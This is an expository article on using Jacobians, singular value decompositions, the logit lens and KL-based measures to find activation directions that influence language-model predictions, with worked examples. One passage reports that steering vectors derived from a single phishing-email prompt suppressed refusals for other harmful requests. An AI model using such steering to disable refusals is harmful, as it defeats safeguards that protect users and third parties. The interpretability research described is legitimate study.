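# Using Jacobians to find the internal directions that influence a language model's next-token predictions

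## What are activations, directions and Jacobians?

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Along the way, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Training, rather than engineers, determines what these numbers represent. A Jacobian, a standard tool from calculus, is a matrix of derivatives that gives the rate at which the prediction would change if the activations changed slightly. Jacobians drew attention in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks work inside, in July 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a technique that uses averaged Jacobians to translate activations into lists of words.

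### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which share a basic layout. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the example prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" with Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google with 34 layers.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, in a table. At this stage the vector at "has" carries little beyond the identity of the token, and it would be much the same in any other sentence. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer of the model. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. In bigger models the vector can have tens of thousands of entries.

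The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions: it computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds to each position a weighted mixture of material from the others. Without it, nothing about spinning webs could reach the position of "has". The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (ReLU, for example, which sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$:

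$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it, so the final vector at "has" equals the embedding plus everything that 34 attention blocks and 34 MLPs added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The channel is crowded because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons (the units between its two matrices) as the stream has dimensions. At the middle of a 50-layer model, the layers below therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above.

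After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the vector, which brings it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The result is a score for each token, its logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes none of the probabilities. If the logit of "eight" rises by 2 and the logit of "six" stays the same, the ratio of the probability of "eight" to that of "six" is multiplied by about 7.4.

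### Directions

A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction is a vector $v$ in that space, usually scaled to length 1. We can measure how far an activation $h$ lies along $v$ by taking the dot product $v \cdot h$, or move the activation along $v$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the distance.

We use directions to describe the residual stream because its individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically even though the numbers in the stream would be different. There is therefore no reason to expect the stream's structure to line up with its coordinates. The inside of an MLP is different because ReLU acts on each number separately, which singles out the axes.

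Researchers usually assume that concepts correspond to directions at arbitrary angles, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to setting thousands of sliders, one for each direction. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives reasons to expect this pattern. A neuron that matches its input against a template produces an output that grows with the quality of the match. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a concept stored along a direction in a single step, which it could not do with a nonlinear code. A network with linear codes can also generalize to combinations far from its training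 examples.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for and against the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and pushing activations along it made the model more likely to write about the bridge. But language models seem to store the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Word-vector arithmetic is also less reliable than its fame suggests. One set of embeddings scored 75 percent on a standard analogy test but below 30 percent on a larger one. Results also depend on choosing the right concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black stones from white, but reached 99 percent when the categories were "mine" and "yours".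 The claim that all concepts are directions is therefore false, but the weaker claim that many are is well supported, though Lee and colleagues argue that it has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use such directions to represent more concepts than there are dimensions when the concepts rarely occur together. They called this superposition. It causes interference, meaning that a push along one concept's direction is also a slight push along many others. The idea that large language models do the same is popular but still a hypothesis.

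A Jacobian makes sense even if none of this is true. It measures how sensitive the output is to a small push in any direction, including directions that correspond to no concept.

### From derivative to Jacobian

The derivative of a function at a point is the rate at which its output changes as its input changes. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the derivative is 6, so increasing $x$ by 0.1 should raise the output by about 0.6. The actual rise is 0.61. If $x$ increases by 1, the estimate is 6 and the actual rise is 7. The estimate is exact only in the limit of tiny changes, because the slope changes as $x$ does.

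The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the list of the logit's derivatives with respect to each of the activation's numbers, with the others held fixed. The gradient is a vector in activation space, and it points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. Along any direction $v$ of length 1, the logit's rate of change is the dot product of the gradient with $v$, which is zero when the two are perpendicular.

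Stack the gradients of several outputs as the rows of a matrix and the result is the Jacobian $J$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial y_i / \partial h_j$, the rate at which output $i$ changes with the $j$-th number of the activation. The whole method rests on one formula:

$$\Delta y \approx J\,\Delta h$$

The change in the output is approximately the Jacobian times the change in the activation. This product is the first-order effect. For a unit step along $v$, the first-order effect is $Jv$, and the length of $Jv$ is the output's sensitivity to $v$.

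The letter $y$ can stand for the logits, the probabilities, or the final residual stream before the unembedding. It can also belong to a later token position than $h$. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explain that a small change to the residual stream at one position spreads through the remaining layers to the final vector at that position and every later one. Nudging the activation at "webs" can therefore change the prediction after "has". Each such pair of positions has its own Jacobian.

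In the largest GPT-2, the Jacobian $J$ of the logits with respect to one activation has 50,257 rows and 1,600 columns, or about 80 million entries. It also changes with the text and the token position, because the layers above the activation are not linear. The Jacobian at "has" in the spider prompt therefore need not resemble the Jacobian at "has" anywhere else.

A Jacobian with 80 million entries is too large to read directly, and the standard way to summarize a matrix is its singular value decomposition. All pushes of length 1 form a sphere around the activation, which the Jacobian maps to an ellipsoid. The pushes that land on the ellipsoid's axes are the right singular vectors, and they are perpendicular to one another. The output changes they produce point along the left singular vectors. The singular values are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches or shrinks these pushes, conventionally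 sorted from largest to smallest. So the first right singular vector is the unit push with the largest first-order effect, and its singular value is the size of that effect. A small push along a right singular vector whose singular value is close to zero leaves the output almost unchanged.

Which direction has the largest effect depends on how the output is measured. For example, a push that raises all the logits equally can change them by a large amount without changing any probability. Singular vectors are also perpendicular by construction, while the directions for concepts in superposition are not, so a singular vector may well mix several concepts or match none.

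### Steering, ablation and patching

A Jacobian predicts what a change to an activation would do. An intervention makes the change, in the middle of a run, and lets the remaining layers compute on the result. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, $h \to h + \alpha v$, as in the Golden Gate example. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction:

$$h \to h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

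Ablation can also mean overwriting a whole activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre run, starts the Colosseum run, overwrites one activation with the saved one from the same place in the model, and checks how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift shows that the activation carries information about the landmark and not, for instance, about the language of the sentence.

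Steering and patching are different choices of $\Delta h$ in the formula above. To first order, steering changes the output by $\alpha Jv$, and patching changes it by $J$ times the difference between the two activations. Running the intervention gives the full effect, including the curvature that the first-order estimate leaves out.

Intervening on activations can also show whether they cause a behavior, which observation alone cannot. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activations that predict very accurately whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal by separate routes. The activations would then predict refusals just as well as if they caused them, but changing the activations would have no effect. An intervention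 alters the activation and leaves everything before it unchanged, so if the refusals change, the change came through that activation. Medical researchers need large randomized trials to approximate this comparison, whereas interpretability researchers can rerun the same model on the same text with one vector altered.

Joshi and colleagues add that changing refusals on the tested prompts does not prove that this activation is *the* mechanism of refusal, or guarantee the same result on new prompts. A null result is even weaker evidence, because models often have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost effect. Results also depend on whether a patch spoils a good run or restores a spoiled one. If an answer needs two components, spoiling either one in a good run breaks the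 answer, but restoring only one when both are spoiled does not bring it back.

### The logit lens

Interventions test a direction once somebody has proposed it. To get proposals, researchers often start with a readout, a ranked list of tokens for an activation. The simplest is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, as though the model ended there:

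$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

For the spider prompt, *J-Space* lists the top eight tokens for layers 15 to 30 of Gemma. The lower layers in that range yield generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

That is a plausible trace of a two-step inference, and computing it takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. But in early layers the logit lens often returns gibberish, because the vectors there may not be in the format that the unembedding decodes. Barez and colleagues also stress that the logit lens is a correlational tool. It shows that a token can be recovered from the activation, but not whether later layers use that information.

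Both weaknesses come from the same omission. The final residual stream is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, and what they add depends on $h_\ell$. Its Jacobian with respect to $h_\ell$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial\,(\text{later additions})}{\partial h_\ell}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The logit lens keeps the $I$ and drops the rest. Near the top of the model little remains to be added and the loss is small. Lower down, the dropped term contains nearly all the computation that decides what an activation will do to the output. Computing that term makes it possible to ask something the logit lens cannot answer: of the thousands of independent directions at a given layer, which would change the next token if pushed?

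## How is a prediction's sensitivity to an activation computed?

The most direct method is to add a small amount to one number in the activation, rerun the layers above it and measure how much the output changes. In the largest GPT-2, this takes 1,600 extra runs per activation, one for each number. The estimate is inaccurate if the added amount is too large, because the function curves, or too small, because of rounding errors. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, avoids having to choose an amount by applying the rules of calculus to every operation in the model. The first method is still useful for checking the result.

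### A model with two tokens

Suppose that an activation has two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, that the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and that the rest of the model computes

$$z_A = 2h_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 1), \qquad z_B = h_1 + h_2$$

At $h = (1, 0.5)$ the input to the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU term and its derivatives are zero. The logits are 2 and 1.5, which gives A a probability of 62 percent. The Jacobian is

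$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting the second row from the first gives $(1, -1)$, the gradient of $z_A - z_B$. Raising $h_1$ and lowering $h_2$ therefore favors A over B.

A small step confirms this. Moving $h$ to $(1.01, 0.49)$ should raise the difference by $1 \times 0.01 + (-1) \times (-0.01) = 0.02$. The recomputed logits are 2.02 and 1.50, so the difference rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The match is exact only because the ReLU stays off. It would switch on if a step took $h_2$ past 1.

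### Forward and backward passes

Each layer above an activation is a function applied to the previous layer's output, so the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the activation is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Multiplying these matrices together would take a lot of computation. Automatic differentiation instead multiplies a single vector by each Jacobian in turn, starting from either the activation or the prediction.

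Forward mode starts with a change $v$ to the activation. Alongside each operation, it computes the first-order effect of $v$ on that operation's result. After the last operation, this gives the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$, which is the first-order effect of $v$ on every output. If $v$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, $Jv$ is column $j$ of the Jacobian.

Reverse mode starts with a vector $u$ that gives each output a weight. It runs the model once, stores the intermediate results, and then works backward through the layers to compute the vector-Jacobian product $u^\top J$, which is the gradient of the weighted sum $u \cdot y$. If $u$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the result is row $i$ of $J$, the gradient of output $i$. In the two-token model, $u = (1, 0)$ gives the first row, $(2, 0)$, and $u = (1, -1)$ gives the gradient of the logit difference directly.

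One backward pass yields only one row of the Jacobian because it computes a single derivative for each intermediate number. Backpropagating two outputs together gives the sum of their gradients, so we can't separate them.

According to the documentation of JAX, a software library for automatic differentiation, multiplying a vector by the Jacobian in either mode takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the function alone. Forward mode can discard intermediate results as it goes, while reverse mode needs memory that grows with the depth of the model. The choice between them usually depends on the number of passes. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains that a Jacobian with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes $n$ passes in forward mode and $m$ in reverse. Training has one output, the loss, and up to billions of inputs, so it uses reverse mode,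 which is called backpropagation in this setting. A single logit is also one output, so one backward pass gives its sensitivity to all 1,600 numbers in an activation.

Reverse mode can also compute $Jv$ by differentiating the backward pass. This works because $u^\top J v$ is linear in $u$, so its gradient with respect to $u$ is $Jv$. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) used this "double backward" method in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* to apply Jacobians to the activations of countries, people and other named entities. Each product took only a constant number of passes and didn't require building a matrix.

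### The cost of the full matrix

Computing the Jacobian of all 50,257 logits in the largest GPT-2 row by row would take 50,257 backward passes. Computing the Jacobian of the final residual stream, then applying the normalization and the unembedding, takes only $d_{\text{model}}$ passes, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream (1,600 in this model).

This matrix is square, so forward mode would need as many passes as reverse mode for one activation. Reverse mode still has an advantage, because one backward pass from the top gives a row for every layer and position. The pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects row $i$ for all layers this way. A forward-mode pass gives a column only for the layer and position that was perturbed.

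Software can also process many rows at once. In a small example in the JAX documentation, 128 backward products took 70.5 milliseconds one at a time and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports 22.4 seconds per 128-token prompt for GPT-2 medium on one modest graphics processor. That model's stream has 1,024 entries. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a set of Jacobians for a much larger model, with about 950 billion parameters and a stream of 6,144 entries. Processing 64 rows at a time reduced the work to 96 backward passes per prompt, which took almost nine minutes on eight high-end processors.

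Random projections are a cheaper alternative. Draw a vector $u$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and send it back through the model. Since the average of $uu^\top$ is the identity matrix,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,u\,(u^\top J)\,\right] = J$$

Each backward pass therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the whole matrix, and averaging several reduces the noise. *jspace-lenses* includes a Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose stream has 3,584 entries. The lens was fitted with 32 random projections and 1,000 prompts.

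Thirty-two random projections are far too few to estimate the matrix for a single context, but they can give a usable average over many prompts. The expected squared error, relative to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, is about $d_{\text{model}}$ divided by the number of projections. That ratio is 112 here, so the typical error is more than ten times as large as the matrix. Averaging over 1,000 prompts, with fresh random vectors for each, reduces the relative error to about a third at best.

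Random projections work much better for summaries such as the total sensitivity. The squared length of $u^\top J$ equals the squared size of $J$ on average, and with 32 normally distributed vectors the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 25 percent of the true value. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) used such estimates during training to make an image classifier less sensitive to its input, and one or three projections worked almost as well as the exact calculation. *Q-WAM* (2026) used random projections on a robotics model to estimate the sum of $J^\top J$ over many inputs, which measures how strongly the output responds to each direction. This took 12 backward passes per input instead of 448.

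### Which output?

A sensitivity is always the sensitivity of some particular output, and different outputs can give contradictory answers. In the two-token model:

| Output | Gradient at $h = (1, 0.5)$ | Effect of adding 0.01 to both numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | $(2, 0)$ | $+0.02$ |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | $(1, -1)$ | $0$ |
| Log-probability of A | $(0.38, -0.38)$ | $0$ |
| Probability of A | $(0.24, -0.24)$ | $0$ |

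The change in A's logit alone doesn't show how the prediction changes. Adding the same amount to both numbers raises the logits of A and B equally, so the prediction stays the same. Raising $h_2$ makes A less likely because it raises the logit of B, even though the logit of A has no sensitivity to $h_2$ at this point.

A logit difference can help explain why a model prefers one token to another, such as "eight" to "six" after "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) used this difference to explain why a model chose a target token over a specified alternative, called the foil. The difference ignores all other tokens. A log-probability takes them into account, but its gradient shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, the gradient of $\log p_A$ is $(1 - p_A)$ times that of the logit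 difference. When A already has a probability of 99.9 percent, even a large increase in the logit difference barely changes $\log p_A$.

An activation's effect also depends on the output position. The activation at "webs" may have little effect on the token straight after it but a large effect on the token after "has". By default, the Jacobian lens averages the effects on the current and all later positions, which can hide an effect that is positive at one position and negative at another. Gurnee and colleagues also tested versions restricted to the current position, which is closer to the logit lens, or to later positions, which isolates what the activation contributes to later predictions.

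Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, turned the choice of output into a choice of the vector to send backward. Their aim was to find which tokens of the text influence a prediction, so they differentiated with respect to the input embeddings and not a hidden layer. With $y$ for the final residual stream after normalization and $x_t$ for the embedding at position $t$, the influence of a token is the length of

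$$v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

This length is the largest first-order change along $v$ that a unit push to the embedding can produce. One backward pass gives the score for every token in the text. They proposed three choices of $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of the unembedding, which makes the output that token's logit. In one example, Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, predicted "liberal" for a person, and the method traced the prediction to the word "Columbia". It traced the prediction "conservative" to "the South".
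- Fisher Scope uses the direction at $y$ along which a small push changes the whole distribution most. It suits translation, where several next words may be equally acceptable.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ scales up all the logits, which sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the tokens. Doubling the logits of the two-token model, for instance, raises the probability of A from 62 to 73 percent.

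Fisher Scope needs an extra step because the usual measure of change between two distributions, the KL divergence, has a gradient of zero. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so the starting point is the bottom of a bowl. The steepness of the bowl depends on its curvature:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta x^\top J^\top F J\,\Delta x$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to the embedding, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, computed from the unembedding and the current probabilities. The formula requires no second derivatives of the network. Fisher Scope keeps only the leading eigenvector of $F$, which on Llama-3.2 1B accounted for about 37 percent of the total sensitivity of the distribution to $y$.

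To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across six small models and two datasets, Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations, although neither uses the identity of the correct token. Some of the gains were slight. On one dataset with Llama-3.2 1B, Fisher Scope scored 1.32, Semantic Scope 1.30 and removing random tokens 0.26. The test concerns input tokens, so it is not direct evidence about directions in hidden layers, but the same calculation can be applied there. If the backward pass stops at layer $\ell$, the same three vectors give gradients with respect to that layer's activations.

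### From pixels to concepts

Interpretability researchers first used derivatives to study image classifiers. In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps, which show the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. The maps were often noisy, and researchers developed many variants. One variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of the input. The equivalent for a hidden layer is gradient times activation.

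The gradient measures how a small change in an activation would affect the output. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the activation's current value contributes. In the two-token model, the gradient of the logit difference is $(1, -1)$, and multiplying it by $h$ entry by entry gives $(1, -0.5)$. By this estimate, $h_2$ currently lowers the difference by 0.5, and setting $h_2$ to zero does raise the difference from 0.5 to 1. If $h_2$ were already zero, its gradient would still be $-1$, but its contribution would be zero.

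The same distinction holds for any direction $v$ of length 1. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the current activation $h$, then to first order, steering by adding $v$ to $h$ changes the output by $g \cdot v$, while ablating $v$ changes it by $-(g \cdot v)(v \cdot h)$. An output can be very sensitive to a direction that $h$ does not contain, and ablating that direction has no effect. Neither quantity is better for every purpose. When Liu and colleagues tested the plain gradient (Semantic Scope) against gradient times input, each scored higher in six of the 12 combinations.

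Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, moved the derivative from pixels to directions in a hidden layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced it, gives the example of striped textures. A researcher collects photos of striped objects and random photos, records a layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $v_C$, serves as the direction for "striped". For each image $x$ of some class $k$, such as zebras, the researcher then computes

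$$S(x) = \nabla z_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C$$

where $z_k$ is the class's logit and $h(x)$ the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score near 1 means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for almost every zebra photo.

Later work found problems with both the score and the direction. The score counts a barely positive derivative as much as a large one, and *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that this can make the score vary widely. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that a common type of classifier can yield inaccurate concept directions and therefore arbitrary scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept vectors can mix related concepts and be inconsistent across layers. If the direction is wrong, even an exact derivative does not measure sensitivity to the intended concept. TCAV also requires the researcher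 to choose the concept in advance, whereas the full Jacobian covers every direction, including ones nobody has thought to test.

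## Which directions matter in a single context?

The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian ranks directions by their first-order effect on the logits for one prediction in one context. In the two-token model at $h = (1, 0.5)$, the singular values are 2.29 and 0.87. The first right singular vector, $(0.97, 0.23)$, is the unit-length change to $h$ with the largest first-order effect.

Power iteration finds this vector without building the matrix. It starts with almost any vector, computes its first-order effect with a Jacobian-vector product, applies a vector-Jacobian product to the result, and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector by $J^\top J$, which stretches it most along the top singular vector. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the two-token model gives $(1, 1)$, $(6, 2)$, $(32, 8)$ and $(168, 40)$, and the last points almost exactly along $(0.97, 0.23)$.

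In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand used a version that finds several vectors at once. They worked with the Jacobian of a later layer with respect to an earlier one in Qwen3-14B, an open model, and each pair of layers took about 15 forward passes. On seven evaluations of risky AI behavior, these vectors steered the model more strongly than Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a standard method that adds the difference between average activations on contrasting texts. Some vectors computed from a single prompt about a phishing email also suppressed refusals for several other kinds of harmful request, so singular vectors from one context can affect the model's behavior in quite different ones.

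Most directions have much smaller effects than the top few. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counted the singular values of the logit Jacobian that exceeded a small fraction of the largest one, and found 57 in a Llama model and 139 in a Qwen model. Adding a moderate amount of the directions below this threshold to a steering vector barely changes its first-order effect, so quite different vectors can steer a model in nearly the same way.

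### Measuring the change in probabilities

Singular values measure the length of the change in the logits, which is a poor guide to the change in the prediction. In the two-token model, a push along $(1, 1)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet at length 1 it changes the logits almost as much as the top singular vector does:

| Unit direction | Length of logit change | Change in $z_A - z_B$ |
|---|---|---|
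| First singular vector, $(0.97, 0.23)$ | 2.29 | 0.74 |
| Second singular vector, $(0.23, -0.97)$ | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 2.00 | 0 |
| $(0.71, -0.71)$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Only the last column affects the probabilities, and by that measure the second singular vector matters more than the first.

A better measure is the KL divergence between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p'$. It is the average of $\log(p_i/p'_i)$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the old probabilities. For a softmax it can be written as

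$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = A(z + \Delta z) - A(z) - p \cdot \Delta z, \qquad A(z) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The gradient of $A$ is $p$, so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivatives of $A$ form the matrix $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta z^\top F \Delta z$. For a step of size $\alpha$ along $v$, the logits change by about $\alpha J v$, which gives

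$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

This is the approximation behind Fisher Scope, with the unembedding now part of $J$ instead of $F$.

The quantity $v^\top G v$ is the variance of the logit changes $Jv$ across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero. It is also close to zero if a push moves only the logits of tokens that have almost no chance of appearing. In the two-token model,

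$$G = 0.235 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector of the matrix is $(0.71, -0.71)$, and the eigenvalue for $(0.71, 0.71)$ is zero. A step of 0.1 along the top eigenvector should produce a divergence of 0.00235, and the exact value is 0.00232.

The formula also predicts divergence accurately in real models when the steps are small. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted and measured divergences at three depths in 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

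### A misleading ranking in Gemma-4-31B

The choice of measure gave a misleading result in an analysis of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The analysis used Jacobians averaged over many texts and at first measured influence on the final residual stream before normalization. A few directions seemed to account for nearly all of the influence, but steering along them had very little effect.

Some directions wrongly ranked at the top because the calculation left out the gain, a set of learned numbers by which the final normalization multiplies the coordinates. In this model the gain shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others, so a change along a heavily shrunk direction can be large before the normalization and still have little effect on the logits. Including the gain in the calculation removed these directions from the top of the ranking.

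A second problem was that nearly all the top directions in the early layers raised the probabilities of a huge, scattered set of tokens by tiny amounts. Much of the top direction's effect was on tokens that never occurred in the test corpus. The length of the logit change gives every token equal weight, as if the model were equally likely to produce any of them. The analyst therefore switched to the KL divergence, and took its square root because a few outliers dominated the divergence itself.

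Gurnee and colleagues found that the early layers of Anthropic's models have similar effects on the output, and called them a "sensory" block. After the correction, the analyst concluded that the similarity among Gemma's early layers was an artifact of the wrong measure. The analyst expected the same of Anthropic's models but could not check this. The inference is plausible, though a model with a less skewed gain might not have the first problem.

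### The length of a push

$G$ corrects how we measure changes in the output, but not in the input. We find the most influential direction by comparing pushes of equal length, and length depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its activations. Suppose we rewrite the two-token model to store $k = h_2/10$ instead of $h_2$, and multiply the weights that read it by 10. The model still computes the same function, but the gradient of the logit difference changes from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, -10)$, so the most influential unit push is now almost entirely along the second coordinate.

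Rotating the stream, as in the earlier example from Elhage and colleagues, preserves lengths and angles, but stretching it does not. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the predicted effect of a *given* change to the activation stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. The lengths of gradients and the angles between them can change. Picozzi makes the same point about Euclidean distances between activations, which many interpretability methods use.

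The eigenvectors of $G$ are therefore the most influential directions when all pushes have the same length in the model's own coordinates. Measuring length this way is a reasonable convention for comparing steering vectors, but the model's behavior alone doesn't determine it.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction can change the prediction a great deal without promoting the concept that a researcher has in mind. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a direction on a concept into three factors. They represent a concept by a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measure its expression by the total probability of those tokens. Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each token in the set and a 0 for every other token. The first-order effect of a step $v$ on the concept's probability is $r^\top F J v$, which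 is the covariance between $r$ and $Jv$ under the current probabilities. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

$$r^\top F J v = \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \; \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

**Capacity** is the square root of $v^\top G v$, the sensitivity derived above. It depends on the direction and the context but not on the concept.

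**Responsiveness** depends on the concept and the context but not on the direction. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $m$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. This is 0.5 when $m$ is 50 percent and 0.03 when $m$ is 0.1 or 99.9 percent. A concept is hard to promote when the context already makes it very unlikely or almost certain.

**Alignment** ranges from −1 to 1. It is high if the direction raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the other likely tokens, and negative if it lowers them.

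For token A in the two-token model, a unit push along $(0.71, -0.71)$ has a capacity of 0.69, a responsiveness of 0.48 and an alignment of 1. Their product, 0.33, is the rate at which the push raises A's probability.

To apply this to real models, Shafran and Geva took 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini complete 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once without any concept. They defined a concept's tokens as those that appeared in its completions but never in the neutral completions. This filter is crude because 304 neutral completions are too few to exclude every incidental token, and because it misses anything about a concept that doesn't show in the choice of words.

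They built two directions for each concept. One is the difference between the mean activations on concept texts and on neutral texts. The other is the weights of a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of text apart. They tested both directions at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

#### A few dozen sensitive directions

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ show how the model's sensitivity is spread over directions. Shafran and Geva summarized them with an effective dimension:

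$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This measure equals 10 when ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1 percent of the residual stream's dimensions. It rose from between 8 and 13 in early layers to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

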